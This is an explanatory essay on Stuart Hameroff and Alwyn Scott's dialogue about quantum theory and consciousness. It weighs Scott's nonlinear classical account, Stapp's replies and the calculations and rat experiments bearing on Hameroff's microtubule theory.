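# "A Sonoran Afternoon": Stuart Hameroff and Alwyn Scott on quantum theory and consciousness

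## The dialogue, its authors and the physics it assumes

"A Sonoran Afternoon" is a ten-page dialogue about whether explaining consciousness requires quantum theory. Its authors, Stuart Hameroff and Alwyn Scott, were colleagues at the University of Arizona in Tucson, which lies in the Sonoran Desert. Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, holds that conscious experience depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein cylinders inside the brain's nerve cells. Scott (1931–2007), an applied mathematician, thought that classical physics, the physics of everyday objects, was enough if one considers how very large numbers of nerve cells behave together.

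The dialogue appeared in *Toward a Science of Consciousness II*, which both men edited with the psychologist Alfred Kaszniak. Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott (1998) gave it the subtitle "a discussion on the relevance of quantum theory to consciousness" and placed it directly after chapters by Henry Stapp, Euan Squires and Friedrich Beck, physicists interested in the same question. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy site, gives a different subtitle, "A Dialogue on Quantum Mechanics and Consciousness", and lists the piece as pages 635 to 644. The text does not seem to be openly available, so the positions described below come from Hameroff's and Scott's other writings, mostly from the same years. The order of their exchange and any points that one man conceded to the other cannot be reported here.

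### The physics in the background

In classical physics a thrown ball has one position and one speed at every moment, whether or not anyone is looking. In quantum theory, which physicists worked out in the 1920s to account for atoms and light, a particle can instead be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more alternatives, such as being here and being there. A walk north-east is a rough analogy, because it has a northward part and an eastward part, and it would be odd to ask which of the two it really is. Physicists describe the particle's state with a wave function, ψ, and write the combination as ψ = aψ₁ + bψ₂, where ψ₁ stands for "here" and ψ₂ for "there". The squared sizes of a and b are the probabilities of finding the particle in each place.

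A superposition is more than ignorance about which state a system is in, because its two parts can reinforce or cancel each other, as crossing ripples do on a pond. A coin under a cup is already heads or tails, even if nobody knows which, and those two possibilities cannot interact in this way.

But when someone measures where the particle is, they always find it in one place. This change from a superposition to one definite alternative is called collapse, or reduction. Polarising sunglasses are a familiar example. Their lenses pass light that vibrates up and down and absorb light that vibrates sideways. A photon is the smallest unit of light. One that vibrates at 45 degrees is in an equal superposition of the two, but the lens either passes it whole or absorbs it. Half of these photons pass, at random as far as anyone can tell, and each one that passes vibrates up and down from then on.

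Collapse is puzzling because the basic equation of quantum theory, the Schrödinger equation, is linear. In a linear system, the effects of two causes add up, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). On a kitchen scale, for example, the reading for two bags of flour is the sum of the readings for each bag. A nonlinear system breaks that rule. Pressing a light switch halfway does nothing, and pressing it twice as hard as necessary doesn't make the lamp any brighter. Nerve cells resemble the switch because they fire only when their input passes a threshold.

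Linearity also applies to measurement. If a particle "here" leaves a measuring device in one state, and a particle "there" leaves it in another, then a particle in a superposition of both must leave the device in a superposition too. The equation alone never produces a single result. In 1935 Erwin Schrödinger showed how absurd this becomes by imagining a cat in a box where a superposed particle controls the release of a poison. The cat should end up in a superposition of dead and alive. Nobody has ever seen such a cat, and the reason is still disputed.

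In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, a memoir of his work, Hameroff (2014) reviews proposed solutions to the measurement problem. One is that a conscious observer causes the collapse. Hameroff calls this the Copenhagen interpretation and credits it to Niels Bohr among others. That attribution is loose, because Bohr didn't give the observer's mind this power, and the idea fits Eugene Wigner much better. Another solution is that every alternative continues in its own universe. Hameroff adopts a third, objective reduction, in which collapse is a physical event that happens once a superposition reaches a certain threshold, with or without an observer.

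He also discusses decoherence, the loss of observable interference when a quantum system interacts with its surroundings. Similarly, when rain falls on the pond, the crossing ripples are still in the water, but nobody can make out their pattern. Decoherence makes a system look classical for all practical purposes, and it normally happens extremely fast in warm, wet matter. This is the main reason why nearly everyone, as Hameroff reports, thought the brain was a hopeless place for delicate quantum effects.

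### How each man came to the question

As a medical student in the early 1970s, Hameroff spent time in a cancer laboratory, where his colleagues studied chromosomes and he became absorbed in the machinery that pulls them apart when a cell divides. That machinery consists of microtubules, which are shaped roughly like drinking straws but are only about 25 millionths of a millimetre across. Their walls are regular lattices of units of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them, and neurons are full of them. The lattice reminded Hameroff of the switching circuits in a computer. Burnell Brown, the head of the anaesthesia department in Tucson, later gave him a paper on how anaesthetics break down microtubules and told him that the way to understand consciousness was to study how anaesthetics work. The advice makes some sense, because these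 drugs remove consciousness but leave much of the brain's other activity running.

For over a decade Hameroff's theory had no explicit quantum part. He and several physicists modelled microtubules as automata, grids in which each tubulin changes state according to the states of its neighbours, and used the models to argue that the brain computes far more than people supposed. The usual estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁶ operations a second, from 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, switching a hundred times a second. Hameroff reached the same figure for a single neuron, from a billion tubulins switching ten million times a second, which gave about 10²⁷ for the whole brain. Then somebody asked him how this computation would explain feelings such as love or pain, and he had no answer.

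The same person recommended *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) by the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose argued that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could produce it, and tied consciousness to a form of objective reduction, but he had not identified a part of the brain where this reduction could happen. Hameroff wrote to him, and the two met in Oxford in the autumn of 1992. They then developed orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, the theory that conscious moments are collapses of quantum states in microtubules and that the cell's chemistry "orchestrates" what leads up to each collapse.

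In a Royal Society paper published the same year as the dialogue, Hameroff (1998) observed that people have always pictured the mind in terms of the latest technology: a seal ring in wax in ancient Greece, a telegraph exchange in the 19th century, a classical computer in the 20th. If quantum computers came, he wrote, consciousness might "inevitably" look like quantum computation. He meant this as a reason to take the idea seriously, but it could as easily make a reader suspicious of the idea, since the earlier pictures owed their appeal to fashion and not to anything found in the brain.

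Scott, by contrast, came to the subject through mathematics. He was the founding director of the Center for Nonlinear Studies at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and he continued to work on nonlinear systems when he turned to the brain. His book *Stairway to the Mind* (1995) moves from physics through chemistry and the physiology of nerves to brains and human culture. An appendix covers topics from Schrödinger's cat to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard classical description of a nerve impulse. The book's unifying theme is emergence, in which a higher level has properties that its individual parts lack. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Scott thought that each level of nature adds such properties and that consciousness comes from assemblies of assemblies of neurons, with culture adding a further level.

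One of the reviews collected on the book's web page (Scott 1998) credits Scott with a good case against two rival views, vitalism (the belief in a special life force) and the sort of functionalism that treats biology as irrelevant because a mind depends only on how a system is organised and what its parts do. The reviewer also found Scott's alternative appealing but "still rather vague". That seems fair, since Scott explains where consciousness belongs in the hierarchy but says less about why it should arise there. The same page includes a warm recommendation from Penrose, so the quantum camp did not regard Scott as an enemy.

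Scott had collaborated with Hameroff. Hameroff's University of Arizona *Biographical Sketch* (2016) lists a 1992 paper by Alexei Samsonovich, Scott and Hameroff on vibrations in microtubules and their "implications for intracellular information processing". The simulation, which Hameroff was still citing in 2014, modelled the microtubule wall as a two-dimensional lattice joined at its edges and produced vibration patterns that matched the places where other proteins attach. In the 1994 paper *Quantum Coherence In Microtubules*, Hameroff thanked Scott for "guidance and suggestions". Scott was evidently open, at least in the early 1990s, to the idea that microtubules carry information, but he came to resist the claim that consciousness requires them to do so quantum mechanically.

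### The Tucson conferences and the argument in print

The two men also helped start the conferences at which they disagreed. In 1992 Hameroff attended a small meeting on consciousness in Sierra Vista, Arizona, organised by Gordon Olson, a local physician whose daughter was in a coma. A few months later Olson proposed another meeting, at the university. Hameroff agreed and recruited Kaszniak and Scott, who was then writing *Stairway to the Mind*. The first conference, "Toward a Science of Consciousness", took place in April 1994 in a 350-seat hospital auditorium. It is remembered mostly for a talk by David Chalmers, then an unknown philosopher, who distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining memory or behaviour from the "hard problem" of why there is any experience at all.

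The second conference, in April 1996, moved to the Tucson Convention Center. The 1998 volume, published by MIT Press, was drawn from that conference's invited papers and has more than sixty chapters. Besides the dialogue, Scott contributed "Reductionism revisited" and a joint chapter on creativity. Hameroff also wrote a chapter on whether consciousness set off the Cambrian explosion of animal life and another titled "More neural than thou". A $1.4 million grant from the Fetzer Institute then allowed Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott to set up a Center for Consciousness Studies at the university. Hameroff still runs the conferences, now from the Arizona Astrobiology Center.

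On 5 April 1996 the British weekly *Times Higher Education Supplement* published a special issue for the second conference. Its opening essay, Robinson's *Science's inner frontier*, borrowed a jibe from Scott's book. Scott had written that a physicist who told a major scientific meeting he believed in an all-knowing God would be seen as a "misguided fundamentalist", while many colleagues would welcome one who believed in a Theory of Everything that fixes the whole future from the past. Scott was mocking reductionism, the hope of explaining every higher level from the lowest one.

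Later in the issue, Hameroff and Penrose's *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* (Times Higher Education, 1996) argued that it does. They started from panpsychism, the view that some precursor of experience belongs to physical reality itself, even in lifeless things. If so, they argued, a brain needs some way to reach and organise these precursors, and objective reduction would be a natural candidate. They then asked which structure in a nerve cell could hold a large enough superposition for long enough. It would have to be common, important to the cell, regular like a crystal, able to process information and isolated from outside disturbance. They chose microtubules over membranes, synapses, DNA and other structures. On their account, quantum computing runs unconsciously for up to a second across thousands of neurons, and the collapse that ends it is the conscious event. They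 admitted to "some unproven assumptions". The largest is surely the isolation of microtubules, because everything else in the proposal depends on it.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland replied on the same page of the supplement that Robinson had introduced. Scott took no part in the exchange. Churchland asked whether the theory had hard evidence, whether anyone could test it, and whether it would explain anything if it were true. She wrote that anaesthetics appear to act mainly on proteins in the neuron's membrane, and that the evidence for quantum coherence in microtubules was "only that it might" occur. On testing, she objected that if experimenters found no coherence in microtubules in a dish, a defender could always answer that a living animal might be different. She could not see how quantum coherence would account for memory, hallucination or the effects of attention, and she compared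 its explanatory power to that of pixie dust. She conceded, though, that neuroscience had no framework for explaining how experience arises from the brain, and she applauded the boldness of the attempt.

The supplement also invited its readers to fill in a questionnaire, and about 100 replied. Tony Durham reported later that year that 40 per cent of them favoured the emergent theory that Scott's book had popularised, more than twice the share of its closest rival, and that Hameroff and Penrose had apparently "won few converts". On a separate question, 41 per cent thought that a super-intelligent computer would be conscious, while 68 per cent thought that a snail would be. The web page for *Stairway to the Mind* quotes the 40 per cent figure but inserts "Tucson II" in square brackets before "respondents", which wrongly implies that they were conference delegates rather than newspaper readers.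 Because only about a hundred people chose to reply, the survey is weak evidence even of what the newspaper's readers thought.

Barušs and Moore (1998) surveyed 212 participants at the Tucson conference about their beliefs on consciousness and reality. The questionnaire placed them on a scale from materialist to "transcendent", which is roughly the view that there is more to reality than matter. The scores were substantially on the transcendent side. This is little evidence about emergence either way, but it suggests that the audience was friendlier to bold ideas about consciousness than a typical gathering of neuroscientists.

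Churchland had asked for evidence, but Scott objected to the kind of theory being proposed. In *On quantum theories of the mind*, published that same year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he argued that quantum theory is unsuited to explaining the mind because it is linear, while the distinctive features of brain activity, such as thresholds and the binding of many cells into one assembly, are typical of nonlinear classical systems. The argument was still in circulation seven years later, when the collection *Neural Basis of Consciousness* printed chapters by Hameroff and Scott back to back. The author pages of its publisher, John Benjamins, *Stuart R. Hameroff* and *Alwyn Scott*, list Hameroff's chapter on pages 167 to 200 and Scott's, under its old title, from page 201.

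## Scott's theoretical case for classical physics, and the replies

Scott advised scientists to look to hierarchies of nonlinear classical systems, rather than quantum theory, to explain the brain's thresholds, cell assemblies and global coherence, in which large numbers of cells act together. He claimed that classical theory already explains these features and that quantum theory cannot, because it is linear. His argument for the first claim is much stronger than his argument for the second.

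### How a nerve cell gets its threshold

The nerve impulse is Scott's best example. A resting neuron keeps sodium out and potassium in. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (Summhammer, 2024) gives typical sodium concentrations of 145 millimoles per litre outside the cell and 14 inside, and potassium concentrations of 5 outside and 140 inside. The inside of the cell sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. If incoming signals raise it to a threshold of about −55 millivolts, sodium channels in the membrane open, positively charged sodium rushes in, the voltage rises further and more channels open. The sodium channels then close, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. By then the disturbance has pushed the next stretch of the fibre over its own threshold, so the impulse travels along the fibre.

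In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley turned this process into equations, using measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The main one is

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. The other terms are the currents of sodium (1), potassium (2) and a small leak (3). Each g is the largest conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n describe how far the channel gates are open. They depend on V, so V is multiplied by functions of itself, which makes the equation nonlinear.

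A much simpler equation keeps the threshold and drops nearly everything else:

dv/dt = v(v − 0.2)(1 − v)

In this equation v = 0 stands for rest and v = 1 for full excitation, and a difference of 0.02 in the starting value can determine which of the two v reaches. If v starts at 0.19, its rate of change is 0.19 × (−0.01) × 0.81, or about −0.0015, so v falls to 0. If v starts at 0.21, the rate is 0.21 × 0.01 × 0.79, or about +0.0017, so v rises to 1. The rise is slow at first, but by v = 0.7 it is more than sixty times faster.

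The same equation shows why effects aren't additive. Two inputs that each lift v to 0.15 die away if they arrive at separate times. If they arrive together, v starts at 0.30 and the cell fires.

The equation leaves out recovery, so v stays at 1 when a real neuron would return to rest. It also describes only one point on the fibre. Adding a term for the spread of voltage along the fibre produces a front between rest and excitation that travels at a fixed speed and with a fixed shape, like a flame along a fuse. Spreading alone would smear the front out, but the nonlinear term keeps it sharp. Scott had this kind of coherence in mind.

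### From cells to minds

Nonlinearity also supports Scott's account of emergence. Inputs to a nonlinear system can combine to produce effects one wouldn't expect from each input alone, whereas in a linear system their effects simply add up.

Scott's hierarchy runs from physics up to culture, and each level grows out of the one below. According to the publisher's description on the Ceptual Institute's *Stairway to the Mind* page, no step of the stairway can be left out. A reviewer elsewhere on the site (Ceptual Institute, 1998) highlights Scott's idea that consciousness is "an atom at the level of human culture", the unit from which the next level is made. Scott compared the emergence of consciousness with the emergence of life. A bacterium is alive although none of its molecules are, and few biologists now think it needs an extra ingredient to be alive.

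Cell assemblies are intermediate in scale between the neuron and the whole brain. Neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections, so that activity in some of them can set off the rest. An assembly therefore has something like a threshold of its own, since activity spreads through the group if enough cells are active and otherwise dies away. Scott could thus use the same kind of mathematics at several levels without claiming that the higher levels are merely larger versions of the lower ones.

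He also thought that influence runs down the stairway as well as up. In a review quoted in MindBlog's *Stairways to the Mind* (2007), Willis Harman credits him with recognising that consciousness can act on the biological and physical levels. The publisher even promises a view in which materialism and dualism "co-exist". This is odd for a theory based on classical physics, in which the motion of the parts already seems to determine everything.

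### Linear waves and nonlinear fields

Henry Stapp, a physicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wrote a reply to Scott in 1997. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it in 1999 under the same title as Scott's paper. Stapp believes that conscious experiences accompany collapses of the wave function, so he had his own theory to defend, but his reply begins with an objection that does not depend on it.

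Scott had asked whether liquid water is not "essentially different" from gaseous hydrogen and oxygen. Stapp agreed that it is, and answered that quantum theory accounts for the difference. The theory's equation for the wave function is linear, but its equations for the fields that make up matter are nonlinear, much as their classical counterparts are. This nonlinearity lets atoms behave differently together than they do apart.

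To show that the two kinds of equation are compatible, Stapp compared the wave function with a statistical ensemble, an imaginary collection of copies of one system in different possible states. Suppose 100 copies of the model neuron each obey the threshold equation, which is nonlinear, and that 30 start at 0.19 and 70 at 0.21. The 30 end up at rest and the 70 end up excited. A second group of 100 copies, with 50 at each starting point, ends up evenly divided. Merging the groups at the start gives 200 copies, of which 80 end up at rest and 120 excited, the sum of the two separate results.

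The ensemble behaves linearly because its members are alternatives that never influence each other. In symbols, let ρ be the density of copies at each value of v, and let f stand for v(v − 0.2)(1 − v). Then

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(fρ)/∂v

The function f is nonlinear in v, but the equation is linear in ρ. In Stapp's comparison, the wave function corresponds to ρ and the field equations correspond to f. The match is imperfect because the parts of a wave function can interfere, unlike the members of an ensemble. Scott's inference still fails, because a linear equation for the wave function does not rule out thresholds any more than a linear equation for ρ does.

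Water is a poor example for Scott's purpose, because classical physics cannot explain why atoms are stable or why they form bonds. Scott could still argue that quantum theory applies to the lower steps of the stairway and classical dynamics to the steps where neurons are. This would have been a better argument than the one from linearity.

Scott's next example was the soliton, a kind of wave that John Scott Russell reported in 1844. A soliton is a pulse that holds its shape as it travels, but a quantum wave packet usually spreads out, and Scott saw a conflict between the two. Stapp replied that only the position of the soliton's centre becomes uncertain. If many identical solitons set off at slightly different speeds, the group scatters but each soliton stays compact. The spreading wave function describes the scatter of possible positions, and each pulse holds together because it obeys the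 nonlinear field equations.

Scott had already published mathematics that supports this answer. Scott, Eilbeck and Gilhøj (1994), in *Quantum Lattice Solitons*, studied rows of sites in which quanta, the smallest units of vibration, hop between neighbouring sites and attract one another when they share a site. From the energy states of the linear Schrödinger equation they built wave packets that stay bunched. For one of their models, they showed that the average behaviour of a packet with a great many quanta approaches a solution of the classical equation

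i dAⱼ/dt + Aⱼ₊₁ + Aⱼ₋₁ + γ|Aⱼ|²Aⱼ = 0

Here Aⱼ is the size and phase of the vibration at site j, and γ is the strength of the nonlinearity compared with the hopping. The cubic last term makes this classical law nonlinear, although it emerges from a linear quantum one. When γ is large, both the classical soliton and the large quantum packet become stuck in place. *Solitary excitations in one-dimensional spin chains* (2012) describes a similar correspondence in chains of magnetic spins, where the quantum packets follow the classical solitons despite some spreading.

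So the argument from linearity fails, and Scott's own results help show why. They do support the more modest conclusion that once a system contains very many quanta, the classical equation is usually accurate and far easier to use.

### A tennis ball and a calcium ion

Scott also argued from size, pointing out how little the wave function of Steffi Graf's tennis ball spreads. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, confining an object of mass m to a width Δx makes its velocity uncertain by about ħ/(mΔx), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a 58-gram ball confined to a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, this is roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At that rate, the wave function would spread by less than a thousandth of a millimetre over the age of the universe.

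Stapp answered that a calcium ion makes a fairer test. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium ions enter through narrow channels and travel to trigger sites, where they cause a vesicle, a tiny packet of chemical transmitter, to empty into the gap before the next cell. Stapp's estimate has three steps.

1. The channel is about 1 nanometre wide and the ion's mass is about 6.6 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so its velocity is uncertain by about 1.5 metres per second.
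2. This is about 0.004 of the ion's thermal speed, the speed it has because it is warm. The thermal speed is therefore about 375 metres per second, and the ion would cover the 50 nanometres to the trigger site in about 0.13 billionths of a second.
3. In that time the uncertainty in position grows to 1.5 metres per second × 0.13 billionths of a second, or about 0.2 nanometres.

This is about the width of the ion and, according to Stapp, of its target. The ion's wave function would therefore include a part in which the ion hits the target and a part in which it misses. N such releases would give 2^N combinations of hits and misses. In *Quantum Ontology and Mind-Matter Synthesis*, Stapp (1998) accepted that the rest of the brain could be classical, but argued that different combinations would push it towards different stable patterns, each a "template for action". Collapse would then determine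 what the person does.

Stapp's estimate assumes that the ion flies straight to its target at thermal speed, but the water inside a cell prevents this. According to Summhammer, an ion diffuses through repeated collisions, and the superposition that each collision produces typically decoheres in less than a picosecond, a millionth of a millionth of a second. Stapp's uninterrupted flight would last about 130 picoseconds. In an earlier paper, *Chance, Choice, and Consciousness* (1995), Stapp had used a more realistic travel time of 200 microseconds, but he still multiplied it by the velocity uncertainty of a freely moving ion, which an ion in water is not. He got a spread of 0.04 centimetres, which is two million times the later figure and hundreds of times the width of a typical nerve terminal.

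Heat is a further problem for Stapp's argument. An ion that diffuses 50 nanometres could have gone in almost any direction, so its possible positions cover a region tens of nanometres across, more than a hundred times wider than the 0.2 nanometres of quantum spread in Stapp's estimate. A classical model with random collisions already makes it uncertain whether the ion will arrive, and adding the quantum spread would hardly change the odds.

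Stapp maintained that thermal noise does not diminish the quantum effect. He has a case in one respect, because collisions don't remove quantum uncertainty and may well add to it, since each has several possible outcomes. Matthew Donald, a Cambridge physicist who holds a different mind-centred view of quantum theory, accepts that uncertainty in neurons is ultimately quantum in origin. Stapp's conclusion that physics doesn't determine whether a vesicle is released may therefore hold even though his calculation fails. But if the quantum contribution looks exactly like ordinary noise, a classical model with random numbers will predict the same pattern of releases.

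A single calcium ion doesn't usually determine whether a vesicle releases its neurotransmitter, either. *Nano-organization of synaptic calcium signaling*, a 2024 review, reports growing evidence that release takes at least five calcium ions acting together. It also describes a mechanism that would need about twelve, because it involves three protein complexes, each with two sensor molecules that bind two ions apiece. *Multiscale modeling of presynaptic dynamics from molecular to mesoscale* (2022) simulates the process classically, with ions that diffuse at random and a vesicle that fuses with the membrane once enough of them have bound. On these accounts, a small shift in one ion's path affects release only when the number of bound ions is already close to the number needed.

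### What collapse would have to do

Scott and Stapp disagreed about what polarons imply for the brain. A polaron is an electron together with the distortion it makes in the surrounding crystal, which moves with it. Scott, who had worked on polarons, said that quantum corrections degrade their global coherence, and he inferred that quantum effects would hinder the coordination that brains need. Stapp replied that this degradation was what interested him. He described it as the wave function separating into branches, each of which represents a different classical possibility. A person experiences only one of them, and the Schrödinger equation does not determine which.

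This reply changes the question from how the brain coordinates its activity to why there is a single outcome. That is the measurement problem, and it arises for a Geiger counter as much as for a brain. Stapp used the Geiger counter example, which is Einstein's, in his 1995 paper. If collapse is real, Stapp can identify some collapses with experiences, but that is an additional hypothesis and does not show that Scott was wrong about coordination.

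Scott also pointed out that the classical Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the nerve impulse well. Stapp agreed but argued that the exact timing of impulses across many neurons might still depend on chance events, and that collapses could act through these events. He expected these collapses to produce "fine-tuned global regularities that classical mechanics could not account for". Such a regularity could test his claim, but he named none, so Scott's point stands.

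Scott's weakest argument was that nobody can write down a Schrödinger equation for Schrödinger's cat, because a cat does not conserve energy. A live cat does eat and give off heat. But Stapp answered that the equation applies to the whole universe, and that physicists find the state of one part by averaging over everything else. The energy of a part can change while the total stays the same. This method is standard, and it fully answers Scott's objection.

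Donald raised a more serious difficulty for Stapp in a 2003 review, *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*. A neuron might fire a hundred-thousandth of a second later in one branch of the wave function than in another. That delay is brief for a neuron, but it is ten million times longer than a picosecond, the timescale on which molecules in a warm brain vibrate. The branches decohere almost at once. By the time the brain could weigh its options, each branch contains its own pattern of firing, and no process in either branch can compare the two patterns and choose between them.

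Stapp later proposed that the mind chooses through the quantum Zeno effect, in which rapidly repeated measurements hold a system in one state or steer it towards another. Donald objected that steering a brain this way would take measurements matched to individual wave functions, and that no biological mechanism could control anything so precisely. Without one, he argued, Stapp's theory needs a little man inside the brain to do the choosing.

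Stapp had a better argument against Scott's account of emergence. In classical mechanics, he wrote, every large object is completely decomposable into its tiny parts. If the laws for those parts fix what the body does, conscious thoughts seem superfluous, because behaviour would be the same without them. But a quantum collapse extending over much of the brain would be a single event with effects of its own, and Stapp thought this fitted the unity of experience. Scott can reply that a traffic jam delays drivers even though it consists only of cars. This is a reasonable defence of higher-level causes, but it makes the influence of mind on matter less dramatic than talk of coexisting materialism and dualism suggests. It also doesn't explain why an assembly of neurons should feel anything when a traffic jam presumably does not.

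Scott was therefore wrong to say that quantum theory's linearity makes it unsuited to explaining thresholds or coherence. But classical equations do already explain the threshold of a single neuron, as he said, and nonlinear networks offer a plausible account of how cells bind into assemblies. His case does not require the brain to be deterministic, since classical models of neurons often include random noise. It could therefore hold even if Stapp (2011) was right, in *Nerve Terminals and the Need to Use Quantum Theory*, to call the claim of classical determinism in living brains "empirically indefensible".

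Even if Stapp were right about collapse, that would not help Hameroff much. Stapp said that his theory needs no long-range quantum coherence, and Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard later accepted, in *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology* (2004), that decoherence reduces the brain's state to a collection of almost classical possibilities. David Bourget notes in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* that Stapp's theory is meant to be immune to the decoherence objection that threatens Penrose and Hameroff's. Penrose and Hameroff need superpositions that last inside microtubules until they collapse in the right way, and Stapp's argument about calcium ions does not make that more likely.

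## Hameroff's microtubule theory, tested by calculation and experiment

Orch OR makes four separate claims: microtubules matter to consciousness, they show quantum effects at body temperature, those effects last long enough to influence the brain, and they end in the way Penrose proposed, with each ending being a moment of experience. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Most of the experiments bear on the first two, but the last two distinguish Orch OR from other theories.

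### From a protein to a conscious moment

*Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, Hameroff's 1998 Royal Society paper, begins with tubulin, a protein about 8 nanometres long that can switch between slightly different shapes. Oily pockets inside the protein, like those where anaesthetic gases lodge, keep water out. The electrons in these pockets attract one another through London forces, which are weak, numerous and quantum mechanical in origin. Hameroff proposed that these forces determine which shape the protein takes. If a pair of electrons in a pocket were in a superposition of two positions, the whole protein would be in a superposition of two shapes and could act as a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit.

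A superposition needs protection from its surroundings, but the brain also has to get information in and out. Hameroff proposes that microtubules alternate between two phases. While the material around them is liquid, they exchange signals with the rest of the cell and compute classically. Then the protein actin sets into a gel around them and shuts out disturbances, and superpositions build up. The cycle could repeat 40 times a second. The superposition would spread from neuron to neuron through gap junctions, where two cells come within 3.5 nanometres of each other.

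It ends at Penrose's threshold. In general relativity mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places at once would produce two curvatures at once. Penrose regards this as unstable and estimates its lifetime as

t = ħ/E

Here E is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition, roughly the energy it would take to pull the two copies of the mass apart against their mutual gravity. After the collapse, each tubulin has one definite shape. The new pattern of shapes continues to compute classically and adjusts the synapses and the membrane, which affects whether neurons fire. Other proteins attached to the microtubules orchestrate the collapse by limiting the possible outcomes. Hameroff's example is a glimpse of a familiar woman. The possibilities Amy, Betty and Carol coexist for 25 milliseconds of unconscious processing. When the superposition collapses, one recognises Carol.

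The formula gives the size of superposition that this would take.

1. ħ is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so for a collapse after 0.025 seconds E must be 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.
2. Hameroff assumes that each atomic nucleus shifts by its own width, a, of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This contributes an energy of Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant and m is the mass of the nucleus. For carbon that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A tubulin weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon nuclei, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules.
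3. Dividing the first energy by the second gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff's own figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close for an estimate of this kind.

Because E grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, a collapse in half the time takes twice as many of them.

| Time to collapse | Tubulins | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 100 milliseconds | 5 × 10⁹ | 5,000 |
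| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that each neuron has ten million tubulins and that a tenth of them take part. Hameroff's 2014 memoir gives a billion tubulins per neuron, which would cut the neuron counts a hundredfold, so these counts are very rough. At the extremes, an isolated atom would stay in superposition for a million years and a one-kilogram cat for 10⁻³⁷ seconds.

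These energies are so small that, without the gel, heat would swamp them. The thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a trillion times the E of a 25-millisecond event. Elsewhere in the paper Hameroff puts the energy of the same event at 10⁻²⁸ joules, more than 20,000 times what the formula allows, but even that is far below the thermal energy. He also argues that the energy arrives within 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which makes it a jolt of about a kilowatt per tubulin, but the short duration increases only the power, not the energy.

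### What Hameroff thinks classical accounts leave unexplained

Hameroff listed five questions: why there is any experience at all, how scattered brain activity forms a single scene and a single self, what turns unconscious processing into conscious processing, how human understanding could be non-computable, and how people have free will.

Hameroff has a good point that those who think experience emerges from complexity, including Scott, have not said how much complexity it takes to go from unconscious to conscious. Penrose's threshold is a definite number, so someone could in principle show it to be wrong.

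His argument about why we experience a single scene is less convincing. Many neuroscientists attribute this unity to neurons firing in step, about 40 times a second, and Hameroff asked why firing in step should join experiences together. A single quantum state spread over thousands of neurons is unified in a stronger physical sense, but one can also ask why that should join experiences together. To explain free will, he compared a decision to the course of a sailing boat. A robot sets the sails by fixed rules, and an unpredictable wind affects where the boat lands. It is odd to call this freedom, since the wind makes the difference.

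### Whether microtubules matter to consciousness

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that the evidence favours the theory. The potency of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil. Doses of different gases also add up, so half an effective dose of isoflurane plus half of cyclopropane works as a full dose. This holds even though isoflurane acts fairly strongly on the GABA receptor, which damps neural activity, and cyclopropane hardly does. Wiest infers that the gases may share one main target, and computer models of their binding to tubulin roughly reproduce the pattern of potencies. Microtubules are therefore a reasonable candidate, but the olive-oil pattern shows only that the gases prefer oily pockets, which many proteins have.

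Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College then gave eight male rats a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*). In repeated sessions before and after the drug, the researchers put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, the point at which it could no longer get from its back to its feet within 30 seconds. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016), with increases in seven of the eight.

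Every rat had its control sessions first, which is a serious weakness because growing tolerance to isoflurane could account for some of the delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance might add 40 seconds, and judged this too little to explain the 69-second delay. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, about ten weeks apart. And when the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, which 40 seconds of tolerance could explain. In their favour, the 40-second estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the rats had begun to go under slightly faster during the control sessions. A group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have helped to settle the matter.

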